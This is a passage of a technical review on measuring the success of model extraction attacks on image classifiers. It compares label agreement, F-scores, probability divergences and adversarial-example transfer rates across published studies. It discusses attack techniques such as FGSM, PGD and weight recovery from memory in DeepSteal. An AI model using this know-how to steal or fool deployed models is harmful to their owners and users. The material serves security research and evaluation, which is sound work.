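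The researchers tested this on pairs of image classifiers, either a victim and a model stolen from it or two unrelated models. They allowed 100 queries and set the threshold so that at most 5% of unrelated pairs caused a false alarm. The heuristic detected 46% of copies trained on the victim's labels, while a comparison on randomly sampled inputs detected 7%. For copies trained on the victim's probabilities, the heuristic detected 78% and the random comparison 46%. A more elaborate method called SAC, which also relies on misclassified inputs, did better, detecting 59% of the copies trained on labels and 81% of those trained on probabilities.

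Their analysis also explains when the overall disagreement rate can be used to infer how often the two models disagree on the victim's errors. Where the victim is right, the suspect can disagree only by being wrong, so this part of the disagreement can't exceed the suspect's error rate. The rest must fall on the victim's errors. Suppose the victim's accuracy is 80%, the suspect's is 95%, and they disagree on 22% of inputs. At most 5 of those 22 points can fall where the victim is right, so at least 17 must fall within the 20% that the victim gets wrong. The suspect therefore gives a different answer on at least 85% of the victim's errors.

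### Top-k agreement and averages over classes

Top-5 agreement, by analogy with top-5 accuracy, is the share of inputs for which the victim's top label is among the copy's five most probable classes. It is at least as high as ordinary agreement, and swapping the two models can change it. A copy that ranks classes at random would reach 50% with ten classes and 0.5% with a thousand. Other definitions, such as requiring the same five classes from both models, give much lower figures. The limits derived above apply only to ordinary agreement.

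Another variation weights the classes equally instead of the inputs. Juuti and colleagues report "test-agreement" as a macro-averaged F-score, whereas the earlier extraction papers that they compare themselves with used the plain share of matching labels. To compute the F-score of a class, treat the victim's labels as the truth. Precision is the share of inputs the copy puts in the class that the victim also puts there. Recall is the share of inputs the victim puts in the class that the copy also puts there. The F-score is the harmonic mean of the two:

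F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The macro average is the plain mean of the F-scores over all classes, so a class with 40 inputs counts as much as one with 900.

Suppose a victim sorts 1,000 photographs of road signs into 900 speed limits, 60 stop signs and 40 yield signs. The copy agrees on every speed limit but also gives that label to half of the stop signs and three quarters of the yield signs.

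| Victim's label | Inputs | Copy gives the same label | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | 900 | 900 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Stop | 60 | 30 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Yield | 40 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

The models agree on 940 of the 1,000 photographs, or 94%, but the macro-averaged F-score is 0.68. Averaging only the recalls would give 0.58. The agreement rate measures how often the copy matches the victim on this mix of photographs, while the macro F-score is lower because the copy has learned the rare classes badly. An attacker who wants to know how the victim treats stop signs would care about the macro F-score.

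Juuti and colleagues chose this measure because GTSRB, a set of pictures of 43 kinds of German traffic sign, has many more pictures of some signs than of others. Their best GTSRB copy scored 62.5% after about 110,000 queries. Plain agreement, the share of pictures on which the copy and the victim gave the same label, could be a good deal higher or lower. For random inputs, the same paper reports plain agreement on 4,000 samples, so its two "agreement" columns differ in formula as well as inputs.

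### From high agreement to copying

High agreement often serves as evidence that one model derives from another. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. The two models agree on a large share of inputs.
2. A model built without the victim would agree with it much less often.
3. Only the victim's answers can explain the difference.
4. Therefore the second model took its behaviour from the victim.

The measured agreement between copy and victim holds for the inputs tested. The argument that high agreement shows extraction usually fails because it assumes that models built without the victim would agree with it less. Two accurate models agree on many inputs simply because both give the correct label. In the ImageNet experiment, top-5 agreement reached 93.93% without any queries to the victim.

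Even after correction for chance, high agreement does not show that one model was copied from another. The correction assumes that the models' errors are statistically independent, but separately trained models tend to make similar errors. Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier, all trained on ImageNet and none copied from another. On three sets of altered images, such as silhouettes and line drawings, the networks were more consistent with one another than people were, although people were more accurate. Goel and colleagues find that language models' mistakes also become more alike as the models become more capable. Two models that have never had any contact could therefore have a corrected score of 0.65.

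Label agreement is evidence of copying to the extent that it exceeds the agreement between the victim and comparable independent models. In Jagielski and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, the models trained on ImageNet's own labels are that baseline. In the four comparisons without the rotation task, querying the victim raised top-5 agreement by 0.71 to 1.40 points. Agreement rose more than accuracy in all four; with all the images and the larger architecture, for instance, agreement rose by 1.13 points and accuracy by 0.56. This suggests that the copies learned some behavior specific to the victim as well as more correct answers, though the differences are small.

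Such an experiment also supports the claim that only the victim's answers explain the difference, since the researchers controlled everything else. An owner who suspects a competitor has no such control. Both companies may have used the same public dataset or started from the same pre-trained network, and either could produce shared mistakes. Godinot and colleagues note that detection methods need a pool of unrelated models to set the threshold, and they give a model trained on a different dataset as an example. A threshold set with such models might wrongly flag a competitor who had trained independently on the victim's dataset. Even without that complication, the error-agreement scores of stolen and unrelated pairs overlapped considerably on one of their two benchmarks.

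For an attacker who wants a stand-in for the victim on which to prepare a second attack, raw agreement is the right figure. Subtracting the level that independent models reach would understate how useful the model is to the attacker. An independently trained model that agrees with the victim on 94% of the relevant inputs serves as well as a copy with the same agreement that took a million queries, provided that the two also match the victim equally well on the inputs the second attack will use. Zhang and colleagues define risk as the agreement reached, which fits this view.

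The reply is sound for an attacker choosing which model to use, but it does not show that the extraction attack caused the agreement. If a model trained on public data would have reached 94% anyway, an attacker whose queries were limited or blocked would still have nearly as good a stand-in. An owner deciding whether to restrict queries therefore needs to know how much agreement the attack adds beyond what public data alone would give. The raw figure is the right one for estimating how well an attacker could predict the victim's answers.

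## Distance between output probabilities

Output divergence is the average distance between the two models' probability vectors over the test set. Unlike label agreement, it reflects how confident the models are. Researchers use several distances, which penalise different errors.

### Four distances

Let p be the victim's probability vector for one input and q the copy's. A common choice is the KL divergence from victim to copy, where the sum runs over the classes:

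KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p‖q), where p is the victim's probability vector and q is the copy's, is zero only when the two vectors are equal. Its terms are weighted by the victim's probabilities, so it penalises the copy most for giving very little probability to a class that is likely under the victim. The reverse divergence, KL(q‖p), mainly penalises the copy for giving probability to a class that has almost none under the victim. The two can differ a great deal, so a paper has to state the direction. The unit also matters, since natural logarithms give nats and base-two logarithms give bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

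The total variation distance, ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|, is the largest difference between the probabilities the two models give to any group of classes. A difference of a given size counts equally whether the class is common or rare. Suppose there are two classes, and the copy gives one of them a probability 0.0099 lower than the victim does. The total variation distance is 0.0099 whether the probability falls from 0.49 to 0.4801 or from 0.01 to 0.0001. The KL divergence is about 0.0002 in the first case and 0.036 in the second, because in the second the copy gives the class only a hundredth of the victim's probability.

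The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both vectors with their midpoint, m = (p + q)/2:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the same whichever model comes first, and it never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. Some papers use its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance, which gives larger numbers for the same pair of models.

Squared logit error is the sum of the squared differences between the two models' logits, or raw scores. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so the evaluator should first subtract each model's mean logit. This distance gives every class the same weight, however improbable the class is. With two classes, logits of (5, −5) and (10, −10) have a squared error of 50, although both models give the first class a probability above 99.99% and the total variation distance between them is below 0.00005.

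The table applies these distances to two copies of a victim that gives probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49.

| Measure | Copy at (0.49, 0.51) | Copy at (0.99, 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Same label as the victim | No | Yes |
| KL, victim to copy | 0.0008 | 1.57 |
| KL, copy to victim | 0.0008 | 0.62 |
| Total variation | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.0002 | 0.19 |
| Squared logit error | 0.003 | 10.4 |

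The first copy is closer to the victim by every distance, but only the second predicts the same label. The second is therefore the better copy for an attacker who only needs to predict the victim's label on this input, while the first is better for one who needs to know that the victim's top labels have nearly equal probabilities.

### Zeros, temperature and hidden scores

KL divergence from victim to copy is infinite if the copy gives zero probability to any class to which the victim gives a nonzero probability. A single such input makes the average infinite. A softmax never outputs zero in exact arithmetic, but rounding can produce one, and some other models, such as decision trees, routinely output zeros. Evaluators often replace zeros with a tiny constant, but the choice of constant affects the result. If the victim gives a class 0.01 and the copy gives it zero, that class adds 0.09 nats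 with a constant of 10⁻⁶ and 0.23 with a constant of 10⁻¹². Total variation and Jensen–Shannon divergence stay finite without replacing zeros.

The figure can also change with the temperature τ, a number by which the evaluator divides all logits before applying the softmax. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities but keeps their order, so it does not affect label agreement. For the copy at (0.99, 0.01), raising the temperature of both models from 1 to 4 reduces the KL divergence from 1.57 to 0.15. Training code often multiplies the result by τ², which would turn 0.15 into about 2.5. KL values that papers report at different temperatures are therefore on different scales.

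An attacker also needs the victim's probabilities, which many services withhold. If the victim returns only a label and the attacker assigns it probability 1, the KL divergence reduces to −ln of the copy's probability for that label. An exact copy of the victim above would score 0.67 and the overconfident copy 0.01, so the worse imitation would look much better.

If the victim returns only its top few scores, the attacker can merge all the other classes into one and compare the shortened vectors. Merging classes never increases KL divergence or total variation, so the result is a lower bound on the true distance, though it can be a weak one. For example, if both models give the same top class 0.7 and the victim returns only that score, the merged distance is zero. But the models may place the remaining 0.3 on entirely different classes, in which case the true total variation is 0.3.

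### When a small distance guarantees the same label

The first copy in the table shows that a tiny distance can still change the label. This was possible only because the victim's two highest probabilities were almost equal. Call the gap between them the victim's margin, m. The following argument shows how large m has to be for the label to stay the same.

1. Suppose the victim's top class is i and the copy's is a different class, k. Then pᵢ − pₖ is at least m, and qₖ is at least as large as qᵢ.
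2. Adding the two gives (pᵢ − qᵢ) + (qₖ − pₖ) ≥ m. In moving from the victim's vector to the copy's, the loss for class i and the gain for class k together come to at least the margin.
3. Neither the loss nor the gain can exceed the total variation distance, because that is the largest gap for any group of classes.
4. So if the labels differ, m is at most twice the total variation. If m is greater than twice the total variation, the labels must be the same.

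Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, extends this to KL divergence by showing that total variation is at most √(KL/2), with KL in nats. A margin above √(2·KL) therefore guarantees the same label. If the victim's margin on an input is 0.5, any copy with a KL divergence below 0.125 on that input gives the same label. With a margin of 0.02, as in the table, the limit is 0.0002, which the first copy exceeds at 0.0008. A copy can be far over the limit and still give the victim's label, as the second copy does.

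Papers usually report an average distance over many inputs, which calls for one more step. Choose any threshold t. The labels can differ only where the margin is t or less, or where the total variation is at least t/2. If the average total variation is v, the second condition can hold on at most a share 2v/t of the inputs. So:

share of inputs with different labels ≤ share with margin at most t + 2v/t

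Bounding how often the copy and the victim predict different labels requires both the average distance between their output probabilities and the distribution of the victim's margins, which papers seldom report. The average distance also puts no useful limit on the error at the worst input, which cryptanalytic work measures separately.

### Logistic regressions copied almost exactly

In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues reported both total variation and label error. Their simplest victims were binary logistic regressions, which compute a weighted sum of the input's features and turn it into a probability. Each probability the victim returned gave the attacker an equation in the unknown weights, so the attacker could solve for them instead of training an imitation. The attack needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies made no label errors on either test data or random inputs, and their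 average total variation was below 10⁻⁹. For logistic regressions with more than two classes, the label error was again zero and the total variation was below 10⁻⁷.

A copy with the right decision boundary but the wrong confidences could also make zero label errors. The total variation figures rule out wrong confidences on the inputs tested.

A third victim, which recognised the faces of 40 people, had 412,160 unknown weights. The attacker collected only 41,216 equations, too few to determine the weights, and obtained a copy with an average total variation of the order of 10⁻³. That is at least ten thousand times the figure for the multiclass regressions. Even so, if the average is 0.001 and t is 0.1, the two models' labels can differ on at most 2% of the inputs plus those where the victim's margin is 0.1 or less.

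### Per-input and aggregate divergence in Marich

An attack can aim to match the victim's probabilities even when the victim returns only labels. Karmakar and Basu (2023), in *Marich*, present such an attack, which selects its queries from public data. They call a copy distributionally equivalent to its victim if the joint distribution of input and predicted label is the same for both models, for every input distribution. Taken literally, this is as strict as functional equivalence, because the input distribution could place all its weight on any single input. In practice, the attack reduces the divergence between the two joint distributions on the queries it selects.

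As a measure of success, Karmakar and Basu, who trained the victims themselves and so could see their probabilities, report the KL divergence "between the prediction distributions" of victim and copy. That phrase could refer to either of two quantities:

per-input KL = average over x of KL(p(x)‖q(x))

aggregate KL = KL(average of p(x) ‖ average of q(x))

Per-input KL compares the models on each input and then averages the distances. Aggregate KL averages each model's probabilities over the whole test set and then compares the two averages, so it shows only whether the models give each class the same average probability. Suppose the victim gives one image 0.9 for cat and another 0.9 for dog, and the copy reverses these. Both models average 0.5 for each class, so the aggregate KL is zero, but the per-input KL is 1.76 nats and the models disagree on both labels. Aggregate KL can never be larger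 than per-input KL.

The definition in *Marich* implies the per-input version. Both joint distributions contain the same distribution of inputs, which cancels in the ratio inside the logarithm and leaves the average of KL(p(x)‖q(x)). The proof in the appendix makes the same step. But Karmakar and Basu give no formula for the divergence they measured. According to the documentation of their code, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *marich*, they computed it on a separate subset of data from the victim's training domain, but the documentation doesn't specify how they averaged it. Given the definition, they more likely used the per-input version, but the published results don't confirm this.

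Karmakar and Basu compare their method with five other ways of choosing queries, including random choice and choosing the inputs on which the current copy is least certain. In the abstract and main text, they report that their copies have a KL divergence about 2 to 4 times lower than copies made with the other methods. In the appendix, which covers more combinations of victim, copy and query data, they report "at least" about 2 to 10 times lower. These ratios make the improvement look larger than total variation would. For small differences, KL grows with the square of the change in probability, so a fourfold reduction in KL corresponds to roughly half the total variation.

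The attack's advantage is smaller on label agreement, which in the same appendix ranges from almost the same as the rivals' to about 30% higher. So in some experiments the attack was clearly ahead on KL divergence but about level on label agreement.

### Students that do not match their teachers

Full access to the victim's probabilities doesn't ensure a close match. The evidence comes from knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains one network, the student, to reproduce the probabilities of another, the teacher. Many extraction attacks train the copy in a similar way, but a developer doing distillation owns both models and can query the teacher without limit. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, measured how closely students match their teachers, using label agreement and per-input KL from teacher to student.

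Distillation worked as expected on an easy task, in which a small network learned to imitate another of the same architecture that recognised handwritten digits. With enough images, the two agreed on more than 99% of test inputs. The match was much worse on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. A ResNet-20 student agreed with its ResNet-20 teacher on about 77% of test images, with an average KL of about 0.84 nats. The student could have matched its teacher perfectly, because it could have used the teacher's weights. The margin argument does not guarantee any agreement at a KL of 0.84, so finding the 77% figure required counting matching labels directly.

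Stanton and colleagues looked for the cause by ruling out alternatives. Larger students did little better, and more varied training images helped slightly. With a teacher that averaged the probabilities of five networks, the best training method they compared reached 86% agreement, while ordinary cropping and flipping of the images at a temperature of 4 reached 84.5%. They concluded that the main obstacle was optimisation, meaning that training failed to find weights that reproduced the teacher even on the training images. The ResNet-20 student agreed with its teacher on 78.95% of those images after 300 passes through the data and on 83.3% after 5,000.

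A further experiment supports this explanation. The researchers started the student from a mixture of the teacher's final weights and random ones. With 25% or less of the teacher's weights in the mixture, the student still ended training far from the teacher. With 37.5%, agreement on the training images rose to nearly 100%. The same procedure could therefore find weights that agreed with the teacher on these images, but only when it started from a mixture that an attacker could not make without the victim's weights.

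A high output divergence is weak evidence that a victim model's behaviour has stayed secret, because the attacker may have received enough information and failed to fit it. The divergence also depends heavily on the type of model and the method of copying, as shown by the contrast with the logistic regressions, where solving equations brought total variation below 10⁻⁹.

Stanton and colleagues included a control that extraction papers could also use. For each student, they trained a second student in the same way from an independent teacher, then compared both students with the first teacher. The second student often agreed with the first teacher nearly as well as the first student did, much like the ImageNet models trained without the victim. The same control would work for KL, which also falls when two models get better at the same task.

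*On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (2023) compares student and teacher probabilities input by input instead of on average. It finds that students tend to exaggerate their teachers' confidence, even on training data, though this did not happen in some experiments with language tasks. Part of the divergence is therefore systematic. An average KL divergence cannot distinguish a copy that is uniformly too confident from one that ranks the classes differently, but the first fault may be easy to correct by changing the temperature.

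*What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022) examines students that gained no accuracy from their teacher. One scored 69.23%, against 70.03% for a network trained independently, but adversarial images made for the teacher still fooled the student more often than the independent network. The student had learned something specific to the teacher without becoming more accurate. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation between imitation and performance. However, it measures imitation by comparing the wording and meaning of the models' answers. The equivalent of the distances in this section would be a KL divergence computed for each token, or unit of text.

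### Membership inference, calibration and thresholds

Membership inference uses a model's confidence to guess whether a record was in its training data, because models are often more confident on those records. Karmakar and Basu tested whether their copies could replace the victim in this attack. When the victim was a logistic regression trained on handwritten digits, membership inference was right for 87.99% of records using the victim, 84.47% using the Marich copy and 78.00% using the best competing copy.

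The Marich copy led to the right answer for 93.43% of members and 57.58% of non-members, which implies that three quarters of the records were members. These percentages should therefore also be compared with a baseline of 75%, the score for always answering "member". Weighting members and non-members equally makes the difference much clearer, with 80.6% for the victim, 75.5% for the Marich copy and 60.4% for the rival.

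The result fits the view that a copy with probabilities closer to the target's reveals more about the training data, but it doesn't isolate the effect, because the Marich copy was also far more accurate at the digits task (73.98% against 52.60% for the most accurate rival). For a convolutional network trained on the same digits, the Marich copy did no better at membership inference than the best rival (90.62% against 90.73%).

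Model inversion also uses probabilities. It reconstructs a typical input for a class by searching for one that the model scores highly. Tramèr and colleagues ran it on their copy of the face-recognition model, and the faces it produced were visually indistinguishable from those obtained with the original. A total variation on the order of 10⁻³ was therefore small enough for this purpose.

Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. About 70% of the answers that a well-calibrated model gives with 70% confidence are correct. Raising the confidence of those answers to 99% would ruin the calibration without changing any label. Stanton and colleagues found that when the teacher was a group of networks, the student closest to it was always the best calibrated, though not always the most accurate. But calibration is measured against the true labels, not the victim's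 outputs, so a perfect copy of a badly calibrated victim is equally badly calibrated.

Probabilities also matter when a decision depends on a probability threshold rather than the top label. A bank might review any payment to which its model gives a fraud probability above 0.2. If the victim gives a payment 0.3 and the copy gives it 0.1, both models label it "legitimate", but only the victim's score would trigger a review. Total variation is the most directly useful distance here because it limits how far the copy's fraud score can be from the victim's on the same payment. If the distance is 0.05 and the copy's score is 0.26, the victim's score is at least 0.21, so the bank would review the payment.

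## Transfer rate of adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to fool a model. For example, an altered stop sign may look the same to a person, but the model labels it a speed limit sign. An attacker can use the copy's weights to compute how each pixel affects the copy's output, which makes such alterations easier to find. The transfer rate is the share of adversarial examples made on the copy that also fool the victim.

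A non-targeted attack succeeds if the label changes at all, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs a wrong label that the attacker chose in advance. Targeted transfer is harder because the two models must have roughly the same decision boundary and the same class beyond it.

Oliynyk and colleagues consider transfer a valid measure of how similar two models are near their decision boundaries. Agreement on ordinary test images is a weaker measure of this similarity because few of those images lie near a boundary. Transfer also differs from label agreement on adversarial inputs, since it counts how often the inputs fool the victim, not how often the two models' labels match. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) uses "transferability" differently, to mean a copy's ability to generalise to related tasks.

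### What counts as a transfer

Let x be the starting input and x′ its altered version, with f the victim and g the copy as before. One common definition is:

transfer rate = Pr[f(x′) ≠ f(x), given that g(x′) ≠ g(x)]

Oliynyk and colleagues give a similar formula, but the printed version requires the victim's output to differ from itself, f(x′) ≠ f(x′). This is never true, so every copy would score zero. The intended condition is f(x′) ≠ f(x).

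Other versions of the transfer rate use a different denominator or count different events. Suppose an evaluator alters 100 images, of which the victim originally labelled 95 correctly. The alterations change the copy's label on 80 images and the victim's on 64, including 60 images on which both labels change. The victim's labels on the five images it originally got wrong stay the same.

| What the evaluator reports | Calculation | Result |
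|---|---|---|
| Victim's label changed, among examples that fooled the copy | 60/80 | 75% |
| Victim's label changed, among all examples | 64/100 | 64% |
| Both labels changed, among all examples | 60/100 | 60% |
| Victim's label wrong, among all examples | 69/100 | 69% |
| Victim's remaining accuracy | 31/100 | 31% |

Dividing by the number of examples that fooled the copy measures only how often success on the copy carries over to the victim, so a weak attack can score high. An attacker who fools the copy on only ten images, and the victim on nine of those, scores 90%. Dividing by the total number of examples takes the strength of the attack into account, but then even a functionally equivalent copy may score below 100%, because its score equals that of a direct attack on the victim.

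Counting wrong labels instead of changed ones credits the attacker with mistakes the victim was already making, which adds five points in this example. The two counts are equal if the evaluator starts only from images that the victim labels correctly, because any changed label is then wrong. Remaining accuracy is 100% minus the share of wrong labels, so lower accuracy means more transfer.

### One set of copies, four transfer rates

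Juuti and colleagues measured transfer on victims that recognised handwritten digits (MNIST, ten classes) and German traffic signs (GTSRB, 43 classes). The victims averaged 98% and 95% accuracy, respectively. In most experiments, the attacker had ten real images per class and generated the other queries, about 100,000 in all. The researchers then altered the real images, changing each pixel by at most 64/255, and counted successes among all the altered images. For targeted transfer, they made nine versions of each image, each aimed at a different wrong class.

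The adversarial examples were made from images the copy had trained on, while label agreement was measured on a separate test set. The two measures therefore differ in the images they use as well as in what they count.

The next table shows how much the transfer rate depends on the method used to make the examples. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) alters the whole image in one step, using the copy's weights to choose the direction of change for each pixel. I-FGSM takes several smaller steps, and MI-FGSM also carries over some of the direction of earlier steps. Each row gives averages over the same ten MNIST copies, which the researchers made with an older attack by Papernot and colleagues. The ± figures are standard deviations.

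| How the examples were made | Non-targeted transfer | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 7.5% ± 2.7 | 1.0% ± 0.4 |
| FGSM | 24.4% ± 5.9 | 8.3% ± 2.0 |
| MI-FGSM | 40.6% ± 8.4 | 17.0% ± 4.3 |
| I-FGSM | 57.4% ± 7.1 | 12.2% ± 2.3 |

Switching from FGSM to I-FGSM more than doubles the non-targeted transfer rate without any change to the copies. I-FGSM gives the highest rate for non-targeted transfer, but MI-FGSM gives the highest rate for targeted transfer.

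Random noise can be generated without a copy of the model, so its 7.5% non-targeted rate is the baseline for the other rows. The targeted baseline is much lower because the image's label must change to one chosen class out of the nine wrong ones. If all nine were equally likely, the targeted rate would be a ninth of 7.5%, or 0.8%, which is close to the reported 1.0%. A targeted rate of 10% is therefore better evidence of a useful copy than a non-targeted rate of 10%.

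### Transfer and agreement can rank copies differently

Juuti and colleagues also developed their own attacks. One generates query images by pushing existing ones towards randomly chosen classes, which brings them closer to the decision boundaries. Another, which they used on traffic signs, changes the colours at random. The table compares these attacks with the older one. Agreement is again a macro-averaged F-score.

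| Victim | Source of the query images | Agreement (F-score) | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Papernot and colleagues' attack | 95.1% | 10.6% |
| MNIST | Random target classes | 97.9% | 39.3% |
| GTSRB | Papernot and colleagues' attack | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| GTSRB | Random target classes | 47.6% | 84.8% |
| GTSRB | Random colour changes | 62.5% | 27.5% |

On GTSRB, the copy made with colour changes has the highest agreement and the lowest transfer. Even the copy with 16.9% agreement produces targeted adversarial examples that transfer more often. Juuti and colleagues suggest that colour changes help agreement because the traffic-sign photographs vary widely in contrast. But the colour-changed queries are not aimed at the boundaries between classes, which may be why the copy reproduces those boundaries poorly.

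On MNIST, both copies agree with the victim on nearly all test images. Their agreement rates differ by only 2.8 points, but one copy's targeted transfer rate is almost four times the other's.

Non-targeted transfer on GTSRB hardly distinguishes the copies. It ranged from 98.4% to 100% across five ways of generating queries, while agreement ranged from 26.1% to 63.9%. One copy had 100% non-targeted transfer with 39.6% agreement. Any of the 42 wrong classes counted as a success and the alteration was large, so almost any alteration directed away from the original label was enough.

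A copy trained on just five real images per class, or 215 queries, reached 91% non-targeted transfer, with agreement of about 18%. Random noise of the same size might also have changed many of the labels, but the researchers tested noise only on MNIST. Without that comparison, the 91% is weak evidence of what the copy had learned.

Transfer is also sensitive to information that barely affects agreement. When MNIST copies were trained on 50 real images per class, using the victim's probabilities instead of its labels raised non-targeted transfer from 48% to 65%. Agreement improved by at most three points in the same series of experiments. This fits the view that transfer depends on the position of the decision boundaries, because an attacker can use probabilities to estimate how close an image is to a boundary.

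The transfer rate also depends on the copy's architecture. Juuti and colleagues took five MNIST networks, with one to five layers, and tested every pairing of victim and copy. A copy with a more complex architecture than its victim usually agreed with it at least as well as a copy with the same architecture did. Yet non-targeted transfer was lower in all ten such pairings, sometimes slightly and sometimes by three quarters. Transfer also varied between pairs with matching architectures, from 99.4% for one layer to 15.5% for five. A low rate can therefore result from a victim that is harder to fool in this way, as well as from a poor copy.

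### How large an alteration is allowed

The maximum perturbation, usually written ε, limits how far any one pixel may change. Larger changes fool more models but are easier for a person to see. On a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.01 allows a change of less than three of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. A limit of 0.5 allows any image to be turned into a uniform grey rectangle. Even two very different models would both mislabel most of these rectangles.

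Oliynyk and colleagues collected the settings of 12 extraction papers that reported transfer scores and found limits from 0.01 to 0.9. Grouping the papers by the largest limit that the table lists for each gives:

| Largest limit listed | Number of papers | Methods of making examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.03 | 3 | PGD in all three, FGSM in one |
| 0.13 to 0.30 | 7 | FGSM in six, PGD in three |
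| 0.50 to 0.90 | 2 | PGD in one, FGSM in the other |

Projected gradient descent (PGD), like I-FGSM, works in many small steps. Some papers used other methods. The most common combination, PGD with a limit of 0.03, appears in only five of the 12 papers. Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that these scores can't be used to compare attacks, because the settings may affect the scores more than the quality of the copy does.

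The papers differ even more than the table shows. It lists only FGSM for Juuti and colleagues, but most of their results came from the iterative methods, which were about twice as effective in their tests. *Careful What You Wish For* (Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães, 2022) measured the accuracy of victims and copies on adversarial examples, which shows how robust each model is but not how often the examples transfer from copy to victim. The limits listed for that paper, 0.03 to 0.15, come from the altered images used to train more robust victims.

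Papers should also state the pixel scale to which the limit applies. Juuti and colleagues rescaled pixel values to run from −1 to 1, so their limit of 64/255 could mean an eighth of the full range or a quarter. The reported size of the alterations suggests a quarter. If the limit were an eighth, no pixel could change by more than about 0.25, and the Euclidean length of the alteration to a 784-pixel MNIST image could not exceed about 7.0, but the paper gives average lengths from 8.5 to 10.3. A reader who applied 64/255 directly to the rescaled values would think the allowed alterations were half their actual size.

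### Remaining accuracy, with a baseline

*DeepSteal* (Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, 2021) reports the victim's remaining accuracy on the adversarial examples, called "accuracy under attack". The attacker knows the victim's architecture, reads part of its weights from the computer's memory and has about 8% of the training data. This is more access than queries alone give, but the same evaluation would work for any copy. The evaluation uses PGD with a perturbation limit of 0.031, about an eighth of the limit in Juuti and colleagues' tests.

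The experiment includes a baseline that most transfer figures lack, a model trained with the victim's architecture and the same 8% of the data but none of the victim's weights. The researchers also attacked the victim directly, using its own weights, to find how low a perfect copy could push the victim's accuracy.

The last column of the table, calculated from the published figures, gives the share of the distance from the baseline to the direct attack that the copy covers:

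share covered = (baseline − copy) / (baseline − direct attack)

Each term is the victim's remaining accuracy on examples from that source. A copy no better than the baseline would score zero, and a perfect copy would score 100%.

| Victim | Accuracy before the attack | Examples from the baseline | Examples from the copy | Direct attack | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 93.16% | 62.58% | 1.89% | 0% | 97% |
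| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 89.96% | 62.08% | 17.2% | 4.63% | 78% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNeXt-50 | 69.7% | 42.7% | 6.61% | 0% | 85% |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 99.05% | 68.28% | 43.5% | 4.32% | 39% |

The baseline model for the first victim had learned nothing from the victim's weights or answers, yet adversarial examples made on it lowered the victim's accuracy by about 31 points. Examples made on the copy lowered it by about 61 points more than that. Reporting only the copy's result, a drop from 93.16% to 1.89%, would attribute all 91 points to the extraction.

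In the GTSRB experiment, the baseline and the copy agreed with the victim on 98.01% and 98.77% of test images, but their remaining-accuracy figures differed by almost 25 points. Juuti and colleagues' traffic-sign copies had almost identical non-targeted transfer but widely varying agreement. Their larger alterations, on smaller images, fooled nearly every victim, while the small alterations in the GTSRB experiment left room for differences. Neither agreement nor transfer is more sensitive in general, because each stops distinguishing copies once nearly all of them score close to the maximum.

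How much the copy helps the attacker depends on the baseline. Rakin and colleagues also list a black-box attack that makes its examples on Inception-V1, a network with a different architecture, and reduces the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18's accuracy to 20.47%. The copy's advantage over that attack is about 19 percentage points, instead of 61. An attacker who could train such a network without the victim would gain much less from copying.

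### Do shared examples show that the models are alike?

A high transfer rate may indicate that the copy closely resembles its victim, since there is good evidence that similarity raises transfer. As Rakin and colleagues used more of the victim's recovered weights, agreement between their CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 copies and the victim rose from 78.24% to 86.97% and then 90.6%. The victim's accuracy on adversarial examples made with the copies fell from 54.8% to 12.49% and then 2.21%.

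Jagielski and colleagues recovered the weights of small two-layer networks almost exactly. They then made adversarial examples on the copies with 20 steps of PGD, limiting perturbations to 0.1 for MNIST and 0.03 for CIFAR-10, and found a 100% transfer rate for every copy. This is expected of near-exact copies, but it does not prove that they are equivalent to their victims. The largest MNIST copy, with 400,000 parameters, still gave a different label from its victim on 0.69% of test images.

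As with label agreement, inferring that two models are similar from a high transfer rate assumes that unrelated models would score much lower. The DeepSteal baseline is evidence against that assumption. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (2025) notes that adversarial examples often transfer between models with different architectures if the models have learned a similar task from similar data.

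That paper's own experiments concern model inversion, in which an attacker tries to reconstruct the faces that a recognition model learned. The researchers gave reconstructions that did not show the intended person to a second model trained on the same private dataset. In the reported cases, the second model still recognised between 73.95% and 97.55% of them as that person. For natural images that did not show the person, the rate was below 1%. The percentages cannot serve as a baseline for extraction because the reconstructions are not slightly altered photographs, but they do show that separately trained models can share very specific mistakes.

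How the attacker trains the source model also affects transfer. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) compares ordinary image classifiers with adversarially trained ones, whose training included altered images to make them harder to fool. None of the models is a copy of another. The paper reports the target's remaining accuracy when changes to the image are limited to 16, or about 0.06 of the full range if pixel values run from 0 to 255. Examples made on adversarially trained models lowered the targets' accuracy more than those made on ordinary models. The adversarially trained targets resisted examples from ordinary models but were surprisingly vulnerable to examples from one another.

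This makes copies harder to compare, since the way a copy was trained might improve its transfer rate without bringing it any closer to the victim. The two effects could also occur together. Khaled and colleagues found that copies of adversarially trained victims inherited much of their robustness, even though the attacker trained the copies on ordinary images. If inherited robustness affects transfer as adversarial training does, such a copy would produce stronger examples against many models, including some other than the victim.

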